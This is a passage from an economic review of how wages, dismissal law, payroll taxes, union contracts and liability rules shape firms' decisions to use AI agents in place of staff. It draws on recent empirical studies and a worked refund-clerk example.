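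The comparison keeps the model the same, so the elasticity does not measure how readily customers switch between rival models such as Claude and Gemini. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts, rather than from customers' choices.

Product launches are better evidence of how models compete. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, but use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Many customers evidently upgraded within one company's range instead of switching companies. Price still matters for easier work. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes businesses using OpenRouter to find cheaper models for less complex tasks.

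Total demand for AI should respond less to price than demand for a single host does, because it is easier to change hosts than to start or stop using AI. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a fall in price is unlikely to raise total spending on AI in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), an industry report that also uses OpenRouter's data, likewise describes overall demand as inelastic. But firms may take months or years to reorganise work around a cheaper tool, and Demirer and colleagues do not rule out a much larger response over that time. The growth in spending since late 2025 is consistent with this, although better models could also explain it.

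These elasticities don't measure how much human work AI replaces. A company that moves its requests to a cheaper host may keep employing the same people. Researchers need to observe firms' spending on both AI and labour to connect the two markets.

### Spending on freelancers and on AI

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, an expense-management company that processes card payments and invoices for thousands of businesses. The paper compares businesses' spending on freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with their spending on the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The sample includes only firms that used the marketplaces in both the first and second quarters of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

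More than half of the businesses that paid freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later. To test whether AI was the reason, Stevens grouped firms by the share of their spending that had gone to the marketplaces. Stevens assumed that firms that relied more on freelancers had more to gain from AI, so a larger shift among them after ChatGPT's release would be evidence that AI was the cause.

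By late 2025, the most exposed firms had reduced freelance marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to the least exposed, while AI's share had risen by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that these firms spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every dollar they cut from the marketplaces. The next group spent an extra $0.30 per dollar, though its results were statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

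A tenfold range is wide, and the paper's figures are not quite consistent. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents per dollar, and Stevens's reported saving of 20 to 25 times implies 4 to 5 cents. At 3 cents, the saving would be about 33 times.

A more serious problem is that, even before ChatGPT, the most exposed firms' spending on freelancers was significantly higher in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so part of the later fall may continue an earlier decline. Stevens acknowledges this but points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted. The way Stevens formed the groups could also produce a fall even if AI had no effect. Some firms will have had an unusually high share in one quarter because of a single freelance project, and their share would drop when the project ended.

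Ramp's data also leave out much of the cost of using AI. Stevens could not observe all the spending on infrastructure, or the pay of the additional engineers who build and maintain AI systems. The AI figure excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta. It also excludes the pay of employees who check the AI's output, a cost that took up much of the potential saving in GDPval. In addition, a firm that hired its best freelancer as an employee would appear in the data to have replaced a person with AI.

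Stevens is Ramp's director of applied sciences and so had access to records that few outside researchers could obtain. But Ramp benefits from the publicity that striking results bring, and its customers are not a representative sample of businesses.

The study gives some evidence that once AI could do freelancers' work, firms moved it to AI at a fraction of the price. It gives less evidence about the effect of wages, because it does not compare firms whose freelancers became more expensive with firms whose freelancers did not. It also does not separate AI agents from chatbots.

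### Better-paid work uses more tokens and more human turns

The cost of using AI also depends on the kind of work. In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic matched work-related conversations with Claude to the occupations that usually do each task. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks.

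Conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. Around 44% of the relationship between pay and tokens arises because better-paid occupations produce different things, such as apps, that take more computing to make.

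People were also more involved in the better-paid work. They sent Claude 1.53 times as many messages, and Claude's replies were 1.34 times as long. If people spent the same amount of time on each message, their time would cost about three times as much for work that paid twice as much per hour. A firm that multiplied the hourly wage by the hours an agent might save, and subtracted the price of the tokens, would overestimate its gain.

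Anthropic interprets the extra turns as a sign that AI is helping well-paid workers more than replacing them. This is reasonable for ordinary conversations, but the figures cover only chat and Cowork, not Claude Code or the systems that firms build for themselves. A turn can also be a new instruction rather than a check on what Claude has done. Anthropic doesn't know who asked for a task and assigns it to the occupation that usually does it, so an intern who uses Claude to draft a marketing strategy counts as a marketing manager.

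People left more decisions to Claude in the kinds of output that used more tokens. They may therefore send more messages and also delegate more, by setting the direction often and leaving many smaller choices to the AI.

### Whether agents are more common in well-paid jobs

Lee, Cheon and Kim's *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) comes closest to relating wages to agents. The researchers collected about 888,000 skill files, or written instructions for how an agent should do a particular job, from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They measured how closely the files' descriptions matched nearly 18,000 work tasks in a US government database, and averaged the results into a score for each occupation. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

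Among occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree, one that paid twice as much as another would score about 0.025 higher, after adjusting for how much of the work existing AI tools could speed up. The average score was 0.11. The pattern was similar for jobs that require less education, but it reversed for jobs that require a master's degree or more, where twice the pay was associated with a score about 0.013 lower. Lee and colleagues suggest that experts' work may be hard to specify in advance, or that experts may have enough control over their work to resist writing it down for a machine.

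Whether AI tools could do the work explained more of the variation in scores (44%) than pay and education did together (35%). This fits the task-based theory.

The score measures delegation only indirectly. It reflects how closely an occupation's tasks resemble the average skill file, and most people who publish these files are technically skilled early adopters. A programmer might write a file for handling insurance claims that no insurer ever uses. The files do not record who pays the worker whose task the agent would do, or whether anyone checks the agent's work. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis on skill files from a separate marketplace and found the same pattern, so it does not depend on GitHub alone. But the study compares occupations that differ in many ways besides pay.

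Very low pay may protect some jobs for a while. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which studies online freelancers in Kenya, argues that firms have automated less where labour is cheap because the gains don't cover the initial costs and the risk of AI errors. The study draws on interviews and a model of tasks, so it offers a plausible explanation but doesn't estimate how much difference a wage increase would make.

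### How AI affects wages

AI may also change the wages themselves. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compared pay in US occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, in finance, professional services and other industries that rely on office work. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that language models could do or speed up.

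In official statistics for 2025, median hourly pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen by 4.9% relative to pay in those at the 10th. In data from Revelio, a company that compiles online CVs and job adverts, the relative fall by 2026 was 8.7% in advertised pay and 10.8% in starting pay. Pay for new jobs should respond first, since employers seldom cut the pay of current staff. The starting-pay figure is the least direct of the three because Revelio estimates many starting salaries from several sources.

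Azar and colleagues found no detectable change in employment, but the rate at which workers in the more exposed occupations moved directly to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 28.8% of the earlier rate. This suggests they had fewer good alternatives, which lets employers pay less without losing staff. The results held when the researchers accounted for remote work and for economic shocks to particular industries or firms. The study measures what AI could do in each occupation, not what employers used it for, so it cannot separate the effect of agents from that of AI in general.

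If these results are right, simple comparisons between pay and AI use are misleading. Suppose high pay leads firms to use AI, which then lowers pay. Someone who compares occupations afterwards will find AI in jobs that no longer pay as well, and will underestimate how much the original wages mattered. Lee and colleagues compared skill files collected in July 2026 with wages from 2025, which AI could already have affected.

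Falling pay may also slow further automation. In the earlier example with junior staff and senior reviewers, a 20% rise in junior pay made the agent cheaper than staff, at $1.52 per refund against $1.70. Azar and colleagues found a relative fall in pay of about 7.5% for junior positions and no statistically significant change for senior ones. If junior pay in the shop then fell by 7.5%, staff would cost about $1.59 per refund, and the agent would save 7 cents per refund instead of 18.

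Other research has not found lower wages. Borri and colleagues estimated US companies' exposure to agents from how closely their share prices moved with growth in agents' token use. In their main estimate, job postings grew 2.11 percentage points less over the next six months at companies with exposure one standard deviation higher, but advertised wages did not fall. This is one of the few results specifically about agents, although share prices reflect investors' beliefs about a company rather than how many agents it runs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of ChatGPT use to official pay records. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out effects larger than about 1%.

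The studies may be less contradictory than they look. If AI reduces pay throughout an occupation, every company that hires for that occupation can pay less, whether or not it uses AI itself. The effect would then show up in comparisons between occupations, but comparisons between companies would miss most of it. The Danish study also covers an earlier period, when people mostly used AI as a chatbot. It is still uncertain how far AI has reduced pay, but the possibility is serious enough that a study of how wages affect AI use must account for it.

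### What a causal study of agents would need

As of December 2026, no known study isolates the effect of wages on firms' use of AI agents, but researchers have studied closely related questions with methods that could help isolate it.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that could adopt GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Firms review their software purchases on schedules set in advance, so some had a reason to consider Copilot earlier than others, regardless of their hiring plans. Among firms that adopted it because of such a review, quarterly hiring of technical staff was 29% lower after a year, with no effect on departures or total technical headcount. The study measures how AI affects hiring, not how wages affect AI adoption. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) does examine a cause of generative AI adoption,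 but that cause is remote work.

To study how wages affect the use of AI agents, researchers would need a change in labour costs that affected only some firms and was not caused by AI. A minimum wage increase would qualify, but it would mainly affect low-paid work such as basic customer service. For better-paid office jobs, researchers could use changes in public-sector pay scales, industry-wide pay agreements or payroll charges such as Britain's. They would also have to allow for changes in the tax treatment of labour and equipment around the same time.

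The study would need a large sample too. If 5% of firms start using agents in a given year, and a 10% wage increase has the same proportional effect as it did on robots, the increase would raise that share to 5.4%. Researchers would need about 48,000 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in a simple comparison. A larger wage increase or faster adoption would reduce that number considerably.

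Finally, to measure delegation and not only the use of agents, the study would need logs of which actions a person approved beforehand. It would also need the wages of the people who approved them and, separately, of the people whose work the agents took over. Researchers could use both wages to test whether higher pay for reviewers leads firms to check less, as the cost comparison predicts.

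## Dismissal law, bargaining rights and payroll charges

Higher wages raise a firm's costs every month, while strict dismissal laws cost it little until it wants someone to leave. Such laws can therefore push a firm that is about to hire towards software, which it can stop paying for at any time. They can also discourage a firm from replacing the staff it already has, because it may have to pay for their departure before the software saves it anything.

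### What it costs to replace staff

In *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, Coatanlem and Coste (2025) estimated what companies pay to restructure in different countries. According to Science|Business, a news service on research policy, the average was 7 months of salary per employee in the United States, 31 in Germany, 38 in France and 52 in Italy. Denmark, at 3.3 months, was cheaper than the United States.

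Suppose the clothes shop has five clerks, who process 60 refunds an hour between them. If an agent does the processing and a clerk checks every refund, the shop needs only two clerks. The agent costs 20 cents per refund to run, the same as the clerks' mistakes used to cost, so the shop saves the full pay of the other three. If dismissing them costs the American average, the shop recovers that cost in 7 months. At the German average it takes 31 months, and at the Italian average more than four years. An agent bought today could be obsolete by then, or could prove too unreliable, in which case the shop would have to hire clerks again. These are averages across companies, and refund clerks in a small shop might be much cheaper to dismiss.

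The same law has the opposite effect on a shop with a vacancy, because hiring a clerk carries a possible dismissal cost that using an agent does not. If the shop has a one-in-four chance of later having to dismiss the clerk, the average German dismissal cost adds nearly 8 months' pay to the expected cost of hiring.

This second effect may be stronger for agents than it was for robots. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) describes an earlier model in which people keep working alongside robots because a firm can hire and dismiss them more quickly than it can buy and sell machines. But a firm that rents an agent by the task can stop using it faster than it can dismiss almost any employee.

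Workers' bargaining power gives firms another reason to automate. Once a carmaker has bought a press that is useless outside the car industry, its workers can demand higher pay, because a stoppage would leave the press idle. Economists call this hold-up. Robots reduce it because fewer people can then stop production. Hold-up probably matters less in an office that rents an AI agent, because the office has little specialised equipment to leave idle.

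### Robots and older technology

*Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2019) found more robots where workers had stronger bargaining rights, using data on 35 OECD countries and 18 industries from 1993 to 2013. Countries whose constitutions protect the rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike used about 5 more robots per thousand employees, roughly the gap between Britain and Denmark. Differences in labour institutions predicted 30% of the variation in robot use, three times as much as differences in population age.

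Presidente tested for hold-up using the share of second-hand equipment in each American industry's capital spending. Firms in industries that buy little second-hand equipment probably cannot resell their own, so they have more to lose from a stoppage. The relationship between labour institutions and robots was up to 20% stronger in these industries.

Traverso and colleagues found the opposite overall. In non-service industries in 18 European countries and the United States, the number of robots per worker grew more slowly from 2006 to 2016 where the law gave workers more protection against dismissal. But this relationship weakened as an industry's capital rose relative to its sales, and it was close to zero in the most capital-intensive industries. They interpret this as hold-up partly offsetting the cost of dismissals.

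The result came from rules that restrict when an employer may dismiss someone at all. Rules that only prescribe a dismissal procedure had no significant relationship with robot use. This makes sense if firms treat paperwork as a minor expense but hesitate to invest when they may be unable to reduce their staff afterwards.

The two studies measure different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Presidente's indices cover unions, strikes and employee representation, but not dismissal law. A strong union can raise pay, and so make a robot worth buying, without making it much harder to dismiss the workers the robot replaces. A dismissal law makes those workers harder to dismiss without raising their pay. The samples also differ, since Presidente's includes Japan and South Korea, which use robots heavily, and Traverso and colleagues' does not.

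Neither study can fully separate the effects of these rules from those of other differences between countries. Only about 3% of the variation in Traverso and colleagues' legal scores came from changes within countries over time. France, for example, has both strong dismissal protection and wide union coverage, so a study of either may pick up some of the effect of the other.

Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, studied five countries that substantially relaxed their rules on temporary work between 2000 and 2016: Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden. They compared manufacturers in these countries, before and after the reforms, with manufacturers in 13 European countries that made no such change.

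After the reforms, the share of innovative firms that introduced new products rose by 10 percentage points, or 15% of its earlier level. The share that introduced only new production methods fell by 10 points, or 35%. The total amount of innovation hardly changed. Among innovative firms that rated cutting labour costs as highly important, 80% had introduced a new production method, compared with 48% of those that called it irrelevant.

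The result suggests that firms look for ways to save labour when they cannot easily hire people for short periods. When they can, temporary workers give them some of the flexibility they might otherwise get from machines. But new production methods include better delivery systems and equipment for new products as well as automation, and only five countries made reforms. Manera and Uccioli could not study rules on permanent staff in the same way because those rules changed too little in those years, so their finding does not contradict Traverso and colleagues'.

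### Dismissal law and AI adoption

Two studies from 2026 cover AI specifically, although neither separates agents from other kinds of AI. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, European Commission, April 2026) found that firms were less likely to use AI in countries with stricter employment protection. The difference was largest among big, established firms.

Canton's Dutch article, *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026), uses a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere, matched to an OECD index of how strictly each country regulates collective dismissals. Firms were 9.5 percentage points less likely to use AI for each one-unit increase in the index. Canton adjusted for firms' size, industry, productivity and exports, and for whether they could find staff with the right skills. For cloud computing, the difference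 was only 1.9 points and not statistically significant.

Canton argues that using AI requires a firm to reassign tasks and retrain or dismiss people, whereas it can move its files to the cloud without reorganising anyone's job. In the paper's model, restructuring costs make a new technology worthwhile only for more productive firms. If those costs also rise with firm size, even a very productive large firm may decide against adopting it.

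But in the same table, stricter dismissal law went with a 9.9-point lower chance of using digital security tools, a slightly larger gap than for AI. Installing security software seldom requires a firm to dismiss anyone, so countries with strict dismissal rules may have firms that are slower to buy several kinds of technology, for reasons Canton's adjustments did not capture. Although the survey covers thousands of firms, each country has only one set of dismissal laws, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than the sample size suggests.

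Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing industries within the same country. They used Eurostat surveys from 2021 to 2025 for 24 industries in 15 EU countries. They reasoned that strict hiring and firing rules should matter most in industries with high staff turnover, and they used American turnover rates because European laws could not have affected them. A country's general slowness to adopt technology would therefore not explain their result unless the lag were larger in high-turnover industries.

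AI use was lower in those industries where the rules were strict. A rise of one standard deviation in the combined measure of strictness and turnover was associated with a fall of about half a standard deviation in the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI. The measure had no statistically significant relationship with the share using no AI. Strict rules may therefore discourage firms from spreading AI through the business, which is also when reorganisation becomes expensive, more than they discourage firms from trying it.

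However, a hotel that loses a third of its staff every year can shrink without dismissing anyone, so dismissal law might matter less to it than to a bank whose staff stay for decades. Cette and colleagues got similar results with two other measures of an industry's exposure, job exit rates and labour's share of output. They describe their findings as associations, and say job protection could also help adoption by encouraging firms to train staff.

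Trade unions dispute the wider argument that job protection explains why Europe lags in AI. *Employment Protection Works* (2026), by TUAC, the body that represents unions at the OECD, attributes the lag to weak capital markets, scarce venture capital and lower public support for research. It notes that countries with very different levels of job protection often have similarly low AI investment. TUAC has an interest in the outcome, but its point about finance is reasonable for companies that develop AI. The point applies less to companies that use AI, such as a retailer deciding whether to subscribe to an agent, and these are the kind of companies that Canton and Cette and colleagues studied.

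There is a better reason to doubt that dismissal costs are the main obstacle. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found that AI did not reduce employment in the short run at European firms that adopted it, while it raised their labour productivity by 4%. If these firms generally kept their staff, few had large dismissal costs. Other firms may still have avoided AI because they expected such costs, and agents that take over whole jobs could make these costs more common.

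### Which differences matter

The type of rule explains the differences between these studies better than the type of machine does, since stricter dismissal law goes with both fewer robots in Traverso and colleagues' data and less AI in Canton's. Firms have tended to save labour where unions are strong or temporary work is restricted, but where permanent staff are hard to dismiss, they have adopted less of the technology that would replace them. This pattern fits the theory, though it rests on a handful of studies, and most countries have several of these rules at once.

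Firm age and size probably matter too. A new firm has no staff to reorganise around an agent and can hire fewer people from the start. In Canton's data, start-ups were 17 percentage points more likely than other firms to use AI, but that is an average across all countries, and start-ups may favour new technology wherever they are. A larger gap between start-ups and older firms in countries with strict laws would be better evidence that the law matters. Canton does report a similar pattern for size, with AI use rising less steeply with firm size where restructuring is expensive.

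Manera and Uccioli's before-and-after comparison has the strongest research design, but it concerns temporary work and old technology. The studies of AI are more relevant but provide weaker evidence of cause. It is reasonable to conclude that strict dismissal law slows the reorganisation of large existing firms around AI, though the size of the effect is uncertain. None of these studies recorded how much the technology did without a person checking it.

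### Waiting for people to leave

A firm can avoid the cost of dismissals by not replacing people who resign or retire. Suppose 30% of the clothes shop's clerks leave each year. Waiting for three of the five to leave would cost the shop, on average, 48 months' wages for work it no longer needs. Dismissing all three at once would cost 21 months' wages at the American average and 93 at the German one. The shop would therefore dismiss them at the American cost and wait at the German one.

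Waiting could also affect how closely the shop supervises its agent. While it still employs the surplus clerks, they can check every refund without adding to the wage bill. The review cost, *c*, is then close to zero, and so is the best unreviewed share. Once they leave, each check costs money again, and the shop has reason to leave most refunds unchecked, as in the original example. Strict dismissal law might keep an agent under closer review for a few years, provided the firm assigns its surplus staff to review. No known study has tested this.

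Some evidence suggests that job protection reduces hiring in general. University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026) summarises research by Koman, Schaefer and colleagues on 164,048 yearly observations of firms in OECD countries. When protection became stricter, firms employed fewer people overall and adjusted employment less when their output changed. TUAC cites other cross-country studies in which firms hired less under strict rules but also cut fewer jobs, so total employment hardly changed.

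The most detailed evidence on hiring and AI comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

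The gap came mainly from hiring, as employers took on relatively fewer young people for exposed work after 2022. Young workers also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this decline was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with the least exposure. Raymond and Dillon found the same pattern among firms that adopted GitHub Copilot.

The ADP data cannot show whether employers stopped hiring because dismissal was too expensive, since all the firms were in the United States and the study did not compare places with different dismissal laws. These employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people, even though they could dismiss workers relatively cheaply. American dismissal law is among the least restrictive. In the index that Traverso and colleagues used, the United States scored 0 for substantive limits on dismissal in 2006, against 0.5 for Britain and 1 for France.

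They may have had other reasons. A manager who leaves a post empty avoids severance pay and the damage layoffs do to morale, and can fill the post later if the AI performs poorly. AI may also be better at beginners' work than at the work of experienced staff. In the clothes shop, waiting for clerks to leave becomes cheaper than dismissing them, even at American costs, if more than about 56% leave each year.

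It is also uncertain how much of the 19% gap AI caused. Employment in more and less exposed occupations followed different paths even before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. At firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cut it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's effect might work partly through education, since models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. They present their findings as early descriptive evidence, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

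Researchers could test whether dismissal law matters by comparing similar occupations in countries with strict and lenient rules. If the law has the expected effect, lower hiring should account for a larger share of any staff reduction in countries where dismissal is expensive.

### Britain in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Britain raised the rate of employer National Insurance, a payroll charge, from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the annual pay at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000. It then passed a law that makes employees harder to dismiss.

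The employer's National Insurance charge rose by about £806 for an employee on £25,000, or 3% of the combined cost of their pay and National Insurance. For an employee on £50,000, it rose by about £1,106, or 2%. The change therefore gave employers slightly more reason to replace junior staff and made senior reviewers a little more expensive. A larger allowance protected some small employers.

A 3% increase is modest compared with the wage changes that researchers have linked to automation. If firms responded to it as American manufacturers did to higher minimum wages, the number adopting robots would rise by about 2.4%, for example from 100 firms to just over 102. No survey of business plans would reliably detect an effect that small.

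*The expected impact of changes in National Insurance Contributions on UK firms* (Yotzov, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) reports how firms in the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey of senior executives, expected the changes to affect them. Of the 2,299 firms that answered between November 2024 and January 2025, 62% expected lower profit margins, 56% higher prices, 53% fewer employees and 38% lower wages. Firms could choose more than one answer, but automation was not an option, so the survey cannot distinguish a firm that planned to replace a clerk with an AI agent from one that planned to close a branch.

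Yotzov and colleagues compared firms that planned to cut staff with those that did not, before and after the government announced the rise in National Insurance. They estimated that the rise had lowered expected employment growth across the economy by 1.4 percentage points. Some of that reduction may have other causes, because expectations were already falling and the minimum wage rose by 6.7% in the same month as National Insurance. In later Decision Maker Panel results, more firms reported cutting employment because of National Insurance than because of the minimum wage.

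The Employment Rights Act 2025 affects dismissal more directly by reducing the time an employee must work before claiming unfair dismissal from two years to six months. This change has not yet taken effect. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), a union notice, gives its start date as January 2027. Since 1 October 2026, employees have had six months instead of three to bring most claims to an employment tribunal.

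A clothes shop that hires a clerk under the new rules has much less time to find out whether it needs the position. This makes leaving the post empty more attractive than hiring someone permanently, but the change matters less for a clerk who has worked there for five years and already has full protection under the old rules.

Employers' stated plans fit this. In a survey of 2,082 employers in December 2025 and January 2026 by the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, 74% expected the Act to raise their employment costs, and 37% planned to hire fewer permanent staff because of at least one of its main reforms. Those reforms also include sick pay from the first day, guaranteed hours and new union rights, so the 37% does not measure the effect of dismissal law alone. The CIPD was pressing the government to compromise on parts of the Act, and its members had reason to emphasise the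 costs.

Employers can reduce their permanent staff without using more AI. An earlier CIPD survey of 2,019 employers, in January 2025, did ask about automation. Among the 79% who expected the planned law to raise their costs, 30% intended to cut jobs or recruit less, and 23% intended to introduce or increase automation. These groups are about 24% and 18% of all employers surveyed. Some employers probably planned both, but the published results do not show how many. The automation figure could also include technology other than AI, such as self-service tills.

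Temporary staff are another option. The CIPD's *Tracking UK law changes under the Employment Rights Act 2025* reports that nearly a fifth of the employers who expected higher costs were more likely to rely on temporary workers, as were a third of all employers in transport and storage. If Manera and Uccioli's findings apply to Britain, easy access to temporary staff should reduce the pressure to automate.

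There is little evidence of what firms have done. The Bank of England's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2025), based on conversations with businesses, reported in December that more firms were not replacing people who left and were looking for efficiency gains instead. These might come from AI or from asking the remaining staff to do more. In City AM's *Tax hikes push firms to automate jobs, says top UK recruiter*, the recruitment company Hays says rising costs have led many firms to turn to AI. Hays talks to many employers, but this is an opinion about their motives.

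There is therefore good evidence that British employers expected to hire less, but very little that higher payroll charges or stricter dismissal rules led them to use AI agents. A better test would compare spending on AI at firms whose National Insurance bills rose a lot with spending at similar firms where the Employment Allowance absorbed the increase.

### When the law or a contract restricts replacement by AI

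In China, an employer may dismiss someone with notice if a major change in objective circumstances makes the employment contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. A Beijing company relied on this rule to dismiss a worker who collected map data after automating the work with AI. The arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not treat its own decision as an outside event. Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case in December 2025 as an example for others.

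Companies can still use AI under the decision, but it can double the cost of dismissing a worker. Chinese law generally sets severance at one month's pay for each year of service, and compensation for unlawful dismissal at twice that. If the clothes shop's three surplus clerks had each worked there for ten years, dismissing them would cost a total of 30 months' pay if lawful and 60 if unlawful. Waiting for three clerks to leave costs about 48. The ruling would therefore make it cheaper to wait for clerks to leave, and not replace them, than to dismiss them. It does not protect the people the shop would otherwise have hired.

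Under British law, by contrast, redundancy is a potentially fair reason for dismissal. It includes cases where an employer needs fewer people for a particular kind of work, even if the employer chose the technology that reduced the need. The employer must still follow a fair procedure.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council. Even when no jobs are at risk, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An AI agent that records which clerk approved each refund, and how quickly, would normally fall under this rule. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. In firms with more than 20 employees, the council can also negotiate over major changes to the business and compensation for those who lose their jobs.

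Much of the burden on the employer is delay. If the five-clerk shop could otherwise do without three clerks straight away, each month of negotiation would cost it a month's pay for all three. The delay is much the same whether the agent will handle a hundred refunds or a million, so it discourages small trials more than large projects. The council may also want limits on the records that managers keep about individual clerks. Such limits protect the clerks' privacy but could make it harder for managers to find out whether the clerks really check the agent's work.

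Research on European companies, cited by Traverso and colleagues, found that firms with employee representatives were more likely to adopt automation technology. The researchers attributed this to representatives favouring machines that make jobs more skilled. Workers may also welcome machines that take over dangerous or exhausting tasks.

Union contracts can also reduce the savings from delegation without changing the cost of dismissal. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios, text produced by AI does not count as literary material, and a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit. A studio can still generate a first draft with AI, but it saves less because it cannot treat the writer who reworks the draft as having only polished someone else's script.

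The contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in 2025 goes further and prohibits fully automated terminals until 2030. Until then, port operators cannot remove people altogether, even if machines become cheaper or wages rise. They can still introduce equipment that works alongside people, subject to the contract's terms. The ban gives dockworkers more security than severance pay would, but it also rules out full automation where it would be safe and worth the cost. The union also won large pay increases, which make automation more attractive to the ports once the ban ends.

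## Liability when an agent causes harm

Unlike wages and severance, which a firm pays whether or not anything goes wrong, liability costs the firm money only when its agent causes harm and somebody makes the firm pay. Liability therefore affects the decision to delegate through *s*, the share of the loss that the firm bears.

### One wrongful cancellation under three legal rules

Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent cancel home insurance policies when customers stop paying. The agent misreads a bank transfer and cancels the policy of a customer who has paid. The customer misses the cancellation email, has a kitchen fire, and learns that nobody will cover the $50,000 of damage.

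If one cancellation in 200 is wrong, and one in 100 of the affected customers suffers a loss like this before noticing, the expected harm, *h*, is $2.50 per cancellation. A clerk can check a cancellation for $1.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to the California Legislature's analysis of a recent AI bill, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury and a loss. American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test to decide whether there was a breach. Under this test, a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. An insurer that skips a $1 check expected to prevent $2.50 of harm is therefore careless and has to pay for the customer's loss. If the check cost $3, skipping it would be reasonable and the customer would bear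 the loss.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The insurer would still have no reason to spend $3 to prevent $2.50 of harm, but it would have to compensate the customer.

Product liability applies to the maker of a defective product, which here is usually the agent's developer. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that American law holds makers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor. For a design defect, the maker is generally liable only if it could reasonably have made the product safer. Courts usually treat an AI system's bad outputs as design defects. Product liability also generally does not cover purely financial losses, such as the customer's loss of insurance cover.

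The customer's best claim may be for breach of contract. The insurer promised in the policy to cover anyone who paid, and having been careful is usually no defence. But a contract does not help outsiders, such as a neighbour whose wall the fire damaged.

The Learned Hand test also makes the legal standard depend on wages. If a check cost $2.40, the insurer would have to do it. A 10% rise in clerks' pay would raise the cost to $2.64, and the insurer could then stop checking without being negligent. Courts rarely calculate this so exactly, but the direction of the effect matters. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that American deployers face only negligence liability and that the test caps the care they owe. Negligence liability also does little to limit how much a firm uses an agent, because an insurer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the remaining mistakes,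 whether its agent handles a thousand cancellations or a million.

### Why firms often pay for only part of the harm

Customers harmed by an agent's decision may never learn that an agent made it, and those who do may be unable to prove that carelessness caused their loss. American courts normally require proof that it probably did. If the chance is only 40%, a customer who lost $50,000 gets nothing, and a firm whose cases are all like this would never pay damages. Some courts instead award damages for a lost chance, which would give the customer 40% of the loss, or $20,000. Herbosch notes that courts do this mainly in medical malpractice cases, and argues for extending the approach to AI.

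Proof is sometimes easier. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from the event itself, without examining the car's software.

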